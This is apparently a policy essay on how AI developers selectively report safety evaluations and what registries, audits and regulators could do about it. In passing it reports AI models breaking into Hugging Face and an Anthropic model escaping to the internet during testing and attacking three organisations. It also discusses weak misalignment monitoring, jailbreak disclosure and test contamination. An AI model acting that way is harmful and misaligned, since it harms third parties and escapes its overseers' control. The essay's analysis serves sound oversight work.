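Under Measure 7.7, developers must give the AI Office the full Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. A developer acting in good faith can deliver it up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim version. The interim version must include the safety argument required by Measure 7.2 and the information on changes in systemic risk required by Measure 7.5, but not the evaluation results required by Measure 7.3. People could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the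 AI Office receives its test results.

The public is entitled to much less. Under Measure 10.2, developers publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary need only describe the results and safeguards at a high level, and developers can remove sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish anything about a model that qualifies under the Code as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model. Most signatories that sell in the US will have to publish a summary under SB 53 anyway.

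Developers have mostly published frameworks and system cards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared companies' published policies with the Code's measures. It listed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, although Meta refused to sign the Code. A framework describes what a company intends to test, not what it found. No complete Model Report seems to be public, so outsiders can't compare one with the system card for the same model.

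### A register of tests on real people

The part of the EU AI Act closest to a clinical trial registry is Article 60, which lets companies test high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before selling them. These are mostly systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment, policing and border control. Before trying an applicant-ranking tool on real job applicants, for example, a company must send a testing plan to the national authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan generally counts as approved. The company must also register the test in an EU database. The test can last up to six months, or up to a year if the company gives notice of an extension.

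The EU AI Act's *Annex IX* lists the contents of an entry: a unique number, the names of those involved, a description of the system, a summary of the testing plan, and details of any suspension or early end. Because the company registers before it starts, even an abandoned test is on record, which a Model Report does not guarantee. But the entry has no field for results. As adopted in 2024, the Act also kept these entries from the public unless the company agreed to publish them.

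The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from July 2026, kept the duty to register real-world tests and allowed more kinds of them. Article 60, which used to cover only systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, now also covers AI in some products already under EU safety law. The EU AI Act's new *Article 60a* lets member states allow real-world tests for a further group of products under their own rules. The Omnibus also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Companies therefore have less reason to hurry, and the database probably contains few tests so far.

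These rules do not cover a developer's laboratory tests of a frontier model, which do not involve the public. If the EU wanted a registry for those tests, it could reuse the requirement that a company register each test before starting it and report if it ends early.

### The first four months of enforcement

Before August 2026 the AI Office relied on what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", and these remain its preferred tool. It can now also demand information, obtain access to a model to run its own evaluations, require safeguards, and have a model withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

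The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers got no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

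In October, the Commission sent further requests about two incidents from the summer. In one, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

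*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. It does not seem to have fined a developer or recalled a model under these rules, and there has been no report of it asking whether a Model Report left out any tests.

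The investigations could settle how far the Act applies to testing. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some legal experts doubt that the Act applies to the two incidents, because both happened during tests. Stanciuc's account gives the opposing view that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development, and under the EU AI Act's *Recital 114*, developers should evaluate models before first release. But those duties might apply only to models that a developer goes on to sell. If so, the AI Office would struggle to demand test results for a shelved model.

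Europe's incident-reporting rules are stricter than California's. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face intrusion under the AI Act, but California said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report.

### Should the results go to a regulator or to everyone?

A regulator can safely receive material that nobody should publish, such as the tasks in a biological weapons test or a method that defeats a model's safeguards. Because rivals won't see the document, developers also have fewer grounds for redactions such as Anthropic's cuts to METR's assessment. Unlike ordinary readers, the AI Office can ask for the model, repeat a test, and punish a developer that misled it.

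Experience in medicine suggests that disclosure to regulators alone is not enough. The FDA had complete files on the antidepressant trials, but the published evidence stayed skewed until outside researchers compared the two. A campaign group, rather than the regulators, noticed the inadequate documents on the EU's newer trial registry. Similarly, the AI Office could know that a system card was one-sided without the card's readers finding out.

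It may also lack the staff to notice. In autumn 2026, three campaign groups wrote to EU leaders to urge full enforcement, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Uuk reports that they objected that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results.

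Publishing developers' test results would also help correct exaggerated alarm. Neither the Act nor the Code requires academics or campaigners who release a frightening transcript to disclose the runs in which nothing alarming happened. A developer's results could show how often the behaviour occurs, but they won't settle a public argument either way if only the AI Office can read them.

Developers can give different details to the public and to regulators. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) take this approach to models that companies use internally. They weigh the benefits and risks of disclosing each kind of information on their list, which they intend for both public system cards and private reports to regulators.

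It would be sensible to share hazardous tasks and full transcripts only with the AI Office and to publish the number of evaluations. For each Model Report, the AI Office could state how many evaluations it covers, on which risks, and how many of them appear in the developer's public documents. If a developer reported twenty hacking suites to the regulator and only twelve in its system card, readers would then know to ask about the other eight. Developers are free to publish these counts themselves, though they might object that even the counts are confidential under Article 55.

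## Who can check that a developer's disclosures are complete?

If a developer states that it ran twelve hacking tests, readers have to trust that it did not run twenty. Reporting standards help readers judge whether the developer describes the twelve well enough, but somebody has to look at the developer's internal records to find out whether anything is missing. Outside evaluators, auditors, regulators and employees can each see some of those records, but nobody seems to check routinely that a system card includes every relevant test.

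### What a reporting standard can show

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the standard for reporting tests related to chemical and biological weapons, sets out the information readers need to judge a published result. It sorts these requirements into six groups and draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society.

| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
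| Threat relevance | The danger that the test bears on, the results that would confirm or rule out a worrying ability, and a sample question with a response |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, the origin of the marking rules, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods used to draw out the model's abilities |
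| Performance | Typical or best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How people did on the same test, or another yardstick and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would have overturned it, predictions for the near future, the time allowed for studying the results before release, and any notable disagreement about them |

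Some of these details can change what a result means. A few developers have reported results only for models with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone got around them. OpenAI once made a published biology benchmark harder by changing its multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones, so readers could not compare its scores with others' unless they knew about the change. A critic with an alarming result could follow the same checklist, and readers would then learn how many runs it took to get that result.

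STREAM's requirements on runs and conditions make it harder to select results within a test, but STREAM does not require developers to list all the tests they began. A developer that ran twenty suites could publish the twelve its model passed, meet every requirement for each, and leave out the eight it failed.

STREAM suggests that when a detail is too hazardous to publish, the developer should give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body vouching for it in the report. A similar statement could confirm that the report omits no relevant test, but the body would first need a way to check that.

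### Working from the logs to the report

A reviewer who starts from a system card can confirm that the tests it lists took place, but cannot find the tests it omits. Accountants have the same problem with debts that a company has not recorded, so they start from other evidence, such as suppliers' invoices, and check that each item appears in the accounts. For AI tests, the best equivalent is probably the record of computing time, because every test uses some.

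A small sample can reveal a large omission. Suppose that a developer ran twenty suites and left out eight. An auditor picks five suites at random from the computing logs and looks for each of them in the system card. There are 15,504 ways to choose five suites from twenty, and only 792 of them avoid all eight omitted ones, so the chance of finding at least one omission is

1 − 792/15,504 ≈ 0.95.

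If the developer left out only two suites, the chance falls to about 45%, and the auditor has to check fifteen to be about as sure as before.

Real logs are messy. Engineers may run one test suite hundreds of times while fixing bugs, and a test on a contractor's computers may not appear in the developer's logs. The developer may also not know everything its records contain. Anthropic used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests, then disclosed in July 2026 that its models had attacked three organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR.

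The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the search found no other case as serious. Preparing the records for an outsider had been enough to reveal that the fourth incident was missing. Anthropic had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and there is no sign that it meant to hide this one.

### What METR saw in the unpublished reports

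Outside evaluators know which tests they ran and can object if a developer leaves any out. UK AISI, for example, published its own account of an incident during its testing of Claude Mythos 5. Evaluators need to see unpublished material to learn about the developer's other tests.

Anthropic has shown METR internal material since 2025. For a pilot report on sabotage risk that year, it gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, an internal review and written answers, and let METR interview staff, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

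In August 2026, Anthropic published a redacted report on the risks from its models and gave METR the internal version, which is the clearest example of what this access can reveal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. Two of the claims are that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities and that Anthropic could probably limit the harm from certain kinds of misalignment. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors the use of its models inside the company.

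Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

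The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much, and could not have corrected for this because a redacted passage looks the same whether its contents are reassuring or worrying.

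Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal report, which Anthropic had written. They could see what Anthropic removed between the two versions, but not any test that it left out of both.

The public version of the same risk report said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the internal version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording accurately gave Anthropic's best guess but left out how close it was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"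 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Reviewers sometimes find that the unpublished version is no worse than the public one. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and still thought that the report generally represented its evidence clearly. A review can also lead to corrections. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to update the public version.

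### Vetoes and redactions

Anthropic had the right to veto Jurkovic and colleagues' review or to redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. But if a developer vetoes a review, readers may never learn that it took place, so published reviews could be as selective as published tests. Developers could prevent this by announcing each review when it begins, much as sponsors register clinical trials.

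Anthropic gave up the veto in October 2026. The six METR staff now working in its offices can publish their conclusions without its consent, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

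METR can tell readers whether its findings depended significantly on anything redacted. Its November assessment of Anthropic's research, where the company removed most of the best evidence, included a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. However, METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

A shorter statement is enough when the redactions matter less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a sentence saying that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Every outside review could include such a sentence, but the assurance would cover only what the evaluators saw.

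### Four levels of assurance

Most evaluators see less than METR does at Anthropic, and readers need to know what conclusions a particular audit can support. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate this. They consider Level 1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more unpublished information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. At Level 4, they could rule out materially significant deception, but Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

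By this scale, no auditor can yet guarantee that a determined developer has hidden nothing, but finding ordinary omissions should be easier. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power, read its governance records and interview its staff. That access would probably be enough for the sampling described above. Auditors could also ask the people who run the tests which results worried them.

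The paper also proposes that each finding lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, since a list of tests that was complete in March may be out of date in April. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could benefit from a larger market for audits, though the paper proposes an official body to hold auditors to account.

### What California's audit laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI audits on 9 September 2026. Neither requires developers to have audits, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that the law does not require anyone to undergo an audit in order to develop or operate an AI model. The other law, AB 1405, regulates auditors.

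SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. Applicants must disclose the benchmarks and methods they would use. Recognised organisations may charge developers market rates but cannot accept a fee that depends on the result, and they must report every year on their methods and any relevant changes in funding. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its model, an audit that followed the recognised standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. That may persuade some developers to volunteer for an audit.

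AB 1405 requires the agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits it covers. They cannot seek a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or other relationship would impair their independence. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the registry, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

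Both laws cover audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An auditor checking compliance with SB 53 could reasonably compare a transparency report with the test records behind it. But SB 53 does not require developers to list every test, so the auditor might have no reason to count them. The auditor gives its report to the developer, and neither law seems to require the developer to publish it. METR's risk assessments probably fall outside both laws, since they measure how dangerous models are rather than whether the company complies with state law.

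The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because California would set its own rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step towards future audit requirements.

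Another California law from September, SB 1119, requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child-safety audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The audits due to start in Illinois in 2028 will probably be the first that a US state requires of frontier developers.

### Regulators and employees

Regulators such as the EU's AI Office and California's Attorney General can demand records that an evaluator can only request, but they need to know what to look for. Volunteers could track overdue clinical trials because a public registry listed the trials that existed. A regulator without such a list of AI tests could order the developer to write one, then check it against a sample from the computing logs.

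Employees know things that no log records. An engineer might remember that the team dropped a test because of a bad score, when the log shows only that the test stopped midweek. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects staff who work on catastrophic risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Contractors who build or run tests may not be covered.

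Whistleblower protection is weakest where selective reporting is legal. The law protects employees who report a violation or a serious danger to the public, but leaving eight "exploratory" test suites out of a transparency report may not count as either. Requiring developers to list every test would also make whistleblowing safer, because employees would know when their company had broken the requirement.

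An employee usually sees only part of a company's testing, and someone with a grievance could leak the one alarming transcript out of a thousand. Officials therefore need the full record to judge a whistleblower's report, as they do to judge a developer's disclosures.

Academics and campaigners face much less scrutiny of their records. If they tested a model through a developer's service, the developer may have logs of every run and could point out that a shocking answer appeared only once in 500 attempts. But researchers would have good reason to object to a company searching their work, and those who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave the developer no log to search. Registering the study in advance is a better solution because it does not depend on the company the study criticises.

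### Who chooses the checker

METR can examine Anthropic's records only because Anthropic lets it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and close ties to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the standard for accountants.

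Under Anthropic's own conditions for independence, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions cover financial ties better than friendships, and it is hard for evaluators to be operationally independent of a company while using its offices, equipment and internal tools.

METR's reviews have been more critical than one would expect from an evaluator under Anthropic's influence. The objection that METR has too few staff is harder to answer. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for one kind of incident, and METR has six people on site. They would have to rely on AI, perhaps Anthropic's own models, to do most of the reading. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has also pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, as EconoTimes reports.

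Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards that do not depend on an auditor's character. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a developer. Standard terms would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a body like the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The paper also calls for urgent work on how to pay auditors so that they depend less on the companies they audit.

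California's ban on fees that depend on an audit's result helps a little, but a developer that dislikes an honest audit can still hire someone else the following year. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the auditors and charging developers for the audits. If that is too ambitious, developers could at least be required to name every auditor they hire and explain why they replaced any of them.

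## Could disclosure duties lead developers to test less or reveal dangerous information?

If an auditor can find omitted tests, a developer has a reason to report every test it runs, but also a reason not to run some of them. Economists have shown that a duty to disclose can discourage companies from learning about their own products, and drug companies seem to have started fewer projects after the US made them post trial results. Most of that drop probably came from companies learning from their rivals' failures. So far there is no clear sign that AI developers test less because of disclosure laws. Disclosure can also help attackers, spoil tests and expose trade secrets, but these risks come mostly from revealing a test's details, not its existence or score.

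### When it pays not to know

Suppose that a test has a 20% chance of revealing a fault in a model. Publishing a clean result is worth 10 to the developer, publishing a fault costs it 60, and publishing nothing is worth 0. If the developer is free to hide faults, testing is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

on average, so it runs the test. If it has to publish whatever it finds, testing is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4,

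so it does better not to test. Readers then learn less than they would have without the duty, because they no longer see even the clean results.

With these payoffs, testing stops being worthwhile once the chance of a fault exceeds one in seven. The duty therefore deters developers that suspect a problem but not those that are confident in their models, so most of the lost tests are on the models that most need testing.

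*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a general version of this problem, in which companies can pay to find out how harmful their products are and consumers cannot tell whether a silent company has bad news or no news. In the model, companies find out more when disclosure is voluntary. They can hide bad news, and they have more to gain from good news because consumers are suspicious of silent companies. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society.

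In their model, the only benefit of voluntary disclosure is more good news, since companies still hide the bad. That seems a poor trade for AI safety. But the model leaves out a company's ability to repair its product after finding a fault. An AI developer can retrain a system or add safeguards, so a test can prevent harm even if its results stay secret, and losing such tests matters more than the model implies. Being able to repair faults also gives developers a reason to test, whatever the disclosure rules.

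A developer could also respond by testing less thoroughly. Suppose a weak test finds the fault only half the time, and readers can't tell it from a thorough one. Under the duty, a developer that runs the weak test publishes a fault 10% of the time, so the test is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, which is 7 more than the thorough test. For a developer free to hide faults, the weak test is worth 9, only 1 more than the thorough one. Weak testing seems a likelier response than no testing, because customers expect to see some results. The incentive to test weakly is also a good reason to make developers report how hard they tried to bring out a model's abilities.

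### Required tests, suspicious readers and later harm

Small changes to the example can make testing worthwhile again, even though the developer still has to publish.

| Change to the example | Value of testing | Value of not testing |
|---|---|---|
| No change | −4 | 0 |
| Customers penalise an untested model by 15 | −4 | −15 |
| A fault that the developer never finds later costs it 50 | −4 | −10 |
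| The developer can announce a repair along with the fault, so a fault costs it only 30 | 2 | 0 |

The most direct solution is to require testing. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly control what companies find out, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. They point out that US bicycle makers have to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers have to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke is toxic. AI tests become outdated much faster than brake tests, and a developer can comply by running a weak one unless the rule also covers testing effort.

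The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, while SB 53 mainly holds developers to the testing they promised in their own frameworks. California may go further. In November 2026 it released its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

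Suspicious readers can have a similar effect without a law. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009), in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, modelled a drug company deciding whether to run another trial of a drug already on sale. If doctors understand the company's incentives, they assume that silence means a bad result. The company therefore runs the trial and posts the result, even if it is inconclusive. With such doctors, a voluntary results database reveals everything companies learn and leads to more trials than no rules would.

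Adding a compulsory registry makes matters worse in this case, because a company that ran no trial can then prove it and is no longer suspected of hiding results. The same thing happened in the earlier registry example, where readers valued untested models more highly once they could see who had tested. That is fairer to developers who haven't tested, but it also makes skipping the test more attractive.

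The experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin showed that real readers are often less sceptical than these doctors. For unsophisticated readers, Dahm and colleagues find that neither having no rules nor combining a compulsory registry with a results database is clearly better. They lean towards the registry and database because these produce information about the drugs that society knows least about.

*Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* reaches a similar conclusion about research that outsiders cannot observe. A company may do extra research and publish all of it to prove that it is hiding nothing, in which case a disclosure law could reduce useful research. The paper also identifies cases in which the company withholds evidence, and a law is more attractive in those cases. System cards give very little information about omitted tests, so AI developers do not seem to feel much pressure to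 prove their honesty.

Liability for later harm also encourages testing. In the example, a developer tests if an undiscovered fault would cost it more than 20, although it would still prefer the weak test unless the cost exceeded 70. Polinsky and Shavell show that the choice of disclosure rule makes no difference under strict liability, where a company pays for all the harm its product causes. Customers know they will be compensated, so bad news does not put them off. If a company pays only when it was careless, disclosure duties again discourage testing. Even strict liability would probably work less well for catastrophic risks, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

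### Drug development after the disclosure laws

Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, studied company-sponsored drug projects from 2002 to 2012, before and after Congress required companies to post trial results. Afterwards, companies were about 5% more likely to suspend a project and started fewer new ones. The changes were larger for diseases where companies ran most of the trials. Hsu and colleagues reason that academics, who have strong reasons to publish, had already revealed more about the other diseases under the journal editors' 2004 rule. This comparison is imperfect because that rule required researchers only to register trials, not to post results.

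Companies seem to have dropped more projects mainly because they learned from rivals' failures. Before the law, a company was less likely to drop a project when rivals dropped theirs, presumably because it faced less competition. After the law, it was more likely to do so, especially when rivals had published the details of their failures. This saved companies from repeating some mistakes, and serious adverse events became less frequent. But some patients may have lost treatments that companies would otherwise have developed. Hsu and colleagues roughly estimate that the health gains from better drugs and the losses from fewer projects were of similar size.

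*Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, 2025) found that drug development slowed after the stricter US rule of 2017. The study looked mainly at phase 2 trials, which test whether a drug works in a few hundred patients.

| Measure | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 trials with results reported within 24 months | 68% | 78% |
| The same, for unsuccessful trials only | 60% | 75% |
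| Median length of a phase 2 trial | About 700 days | About 900 days |
| Phase 1 trials followed by another trial within a year | Nearly 70% | Below 50% |

The rule therefore seems to have worked as intended, particularly for failures, but drug development slowed at the same time. These are before-and-after comparisons, so rising costs or new technology could explain part of the slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues found some more direct evidence that companies were waiting for one another's results. From 2017, but not before, companies were less likely to start a phase 2 trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported.

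Neither paper shows that companies avoided trials because they feared having to publish bad results. Such an effect would be hard to see in this data, which mostly concerns drugs still in development. Companies need trials to get these drugs approved, so they are like AI developers that are required to test. The effect would probably be easier to see in optional studies, such as further safety trials of drugs already on sale.

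The slowdown from waiting is also likely to be smaller in AI. A developer can learn from a rival's report that a training method produces deceptive models, but it still has to test its own model for deception. Most AI evaluations also take far less time than a clinical trial, so a developer saves less by waiting.

### Separate frameworks for the law

Some AI developers now keep their legal commitments separate from their voluntary ones, which is the closest thing to a warning sign in AI. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026, according to the website TensorFeed.

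A developer can be fined for breaking a promise in its legal framework, so it has a reason to put its most ambitious promises in the voluntary document, which is easier to abandon. But the split doesn't show that either company tests less. Anthropic said when it endorsed SB 53 that the law would formalise what it and many other developers already did.

Some evidence also suggests that developers are not retreating from testing or disclosure. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after its models broke into Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company no longer reports results for the easier hacking competitions, but this seems harmless.

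It is too early to be confident about whether disclosure duties lead developers to test less, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and tests that developers choose not to run leave no record. Charnock and colleagues expect that developers may be reluctant to disclose stress tests that suggest their safeguards are inadequate. Developers could avoid such disclosures by running fewer stress tests.

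### Results that help attackers

A full report on how testers got past a model's safeguards would also show criminals how to do it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that releasing the exact prompts or reusable templates that get past safeguards can make misuse easier. It proposes publishing overall results and giving the detailed evidence only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers.

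The AAIMES Network, an international network of government AI institutes, takes the same approach in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's institute published. Its guidance is that evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default. At a minimum, they should explain the test's purpose and method, the model version and settings, the limitations of the results (including the margin of error), and any conflicts of interest. They should consider withholding dangerous material in the test questions, techniques that would help attackers, and questions that could leak into training data.

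The network distinguishes between the public, which gets enough detail to understand the result; trusted bodies such as governments, which can get more sensitive material; and the developer, which may need full details of a weakness to fix it. If test questions are too dangerous to publish, evaluators can explain how they wrote and checked them, and perhaps include harmless examples.

The guidance calls this "selective disclosure", but it is not selective reporting if evaluators withhold the same details whether the model passes or fails. The guidance's main weakness is that, like *STREAM (ChemBio)*, it covers only the tests an evaluator chooses to report. Publishing the number of tests would rarely help an attacker, so safety is a poor reason to omit it.

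Descriptions of safeguards need more care. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out several levels of disclosure to outside evaluators. At the lowest, a developer lists its safeguards in general terms. At the highest, it also shares details such as the exact thresholds at which its filters block a request. These details let evaluators test the safeguards much more thoroughly, but they would also make a leak more damaging.

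Secrecy also has risks. Computer security researchers have long warned against "security by obscurity", which means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. They often report a weakness privately so that the company can fix it before anyone publishes the details. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes a clear process of this kind as critical for AI, but reports many barriers, including terms of service that discourage the necessary research. Some AI researchers have been told to redact parts of their findings. If developers alone decide what is too dangerous to publish, they can use safety as an excuse to hide embarrassing results.

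### Tests that leak into training data

Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include published test questions and answers. A model that has seen the answers can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. It might also learn to refuse the published questions from a safety test while still answering similar ones.

Evaluators sometimes put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, into published test files so that developers can find and exclude them. The AAIMES Network considers it hard to keep any public material out of training data and recommends keeping some questions private. If a model scored 92% on 100 public questions and 70% on 100 private ones of equal difficulty, it would probably have seen the public ones. The network also says that evaluators may have to withhold a large share of the questions, because developers can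 train on new questions modelled on the published ones.

Readers cannot check private test questions, so they have to trust whoever keeps them. The network suggests that impartial bodies, including its own members, could keep the questions. A registry doesn't make the problem worse as long as its entries give only the test's name, version and number of questions.

### Trade secrets and formulaic reports

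Kao (2022) found that drug companies in more competitive markets were less likely to disclose trial results voluntarily, partly to avoid giving rivals useful knowledge. AI developers probably have the same worry. If they respond the same way, voluntary disclosure will work worst where competition is strongest.

A safety test score usually reveals little about how a developer built its model, and SB 53 already allows redactions for trade secrets. Some information is more sensitive. Charnock and colleagues warn that if developers reveal how much computing power they devote to internal AI research, rivals might speed up their own work. This is a reason to withhold the computing figure, but not the safety results.

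Outside assessments raise the same problem. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, developers may be more willing to host assessors if the findings stay private, but then outsiders cannot judge the work and developers face no public pressure to fix what the assessors find. One compromise is to give the developer a limited time to correct errors in the report and request redactions, while the assessors keep control of it.

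Another drawback is paperwork. A developer worried about fines may have its lawyers write long, vague reports that technically comply but contain little useful information. The AAIMES Network supports reporting templates but warns that rigid ones can encourage gaming. Short, specific fields would help more than extra pages. *STREAM (ChemBio)* comes with a three-page template, and a list of tests begun could be even shorter. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in developers' frameworks among the important choices California faces in implementing SB 53.

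### Delayed and confidential entries

A registry could announce a test immediately but delay the result until the developer has had time to repair any fault. If it delayed only bad results, though, attackers could infer from a delay that the model had an unrepaired weakness, and the public record would meanwhile contain only good results. It would be better to apply the same delay, perhaps 90 days, to every result in a hazardous category. The delay also needs a fixed end, or a developer could keep a fault secret by never repairing it.

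Developers would have less reason to avoid testing if they reported results only to a regulator. If a developer loses 20 instead of 60 when it reports a fault confidentially, and still gains 10 from a clean result, then with a 20% chance of a fault the expected value of testing is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the developer runs the test. But if developers can publish their clean results and keep their faults confidential, the law itself creates selective reporting. If the registry also publishes the number of tests, readers can guess that the missing results were bad, and the developer again bears much of the original loss.

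Any disclosure rule that fully informs readers also exposes developers to the consequences of bad results. For the most serious risks, it therefore seems safer to require tests than to rely on developers to volunteer for them. Confidential entries make more sense for optional and exploratory tests, provided that developers cannot advertise their successes while keeping their failures private.
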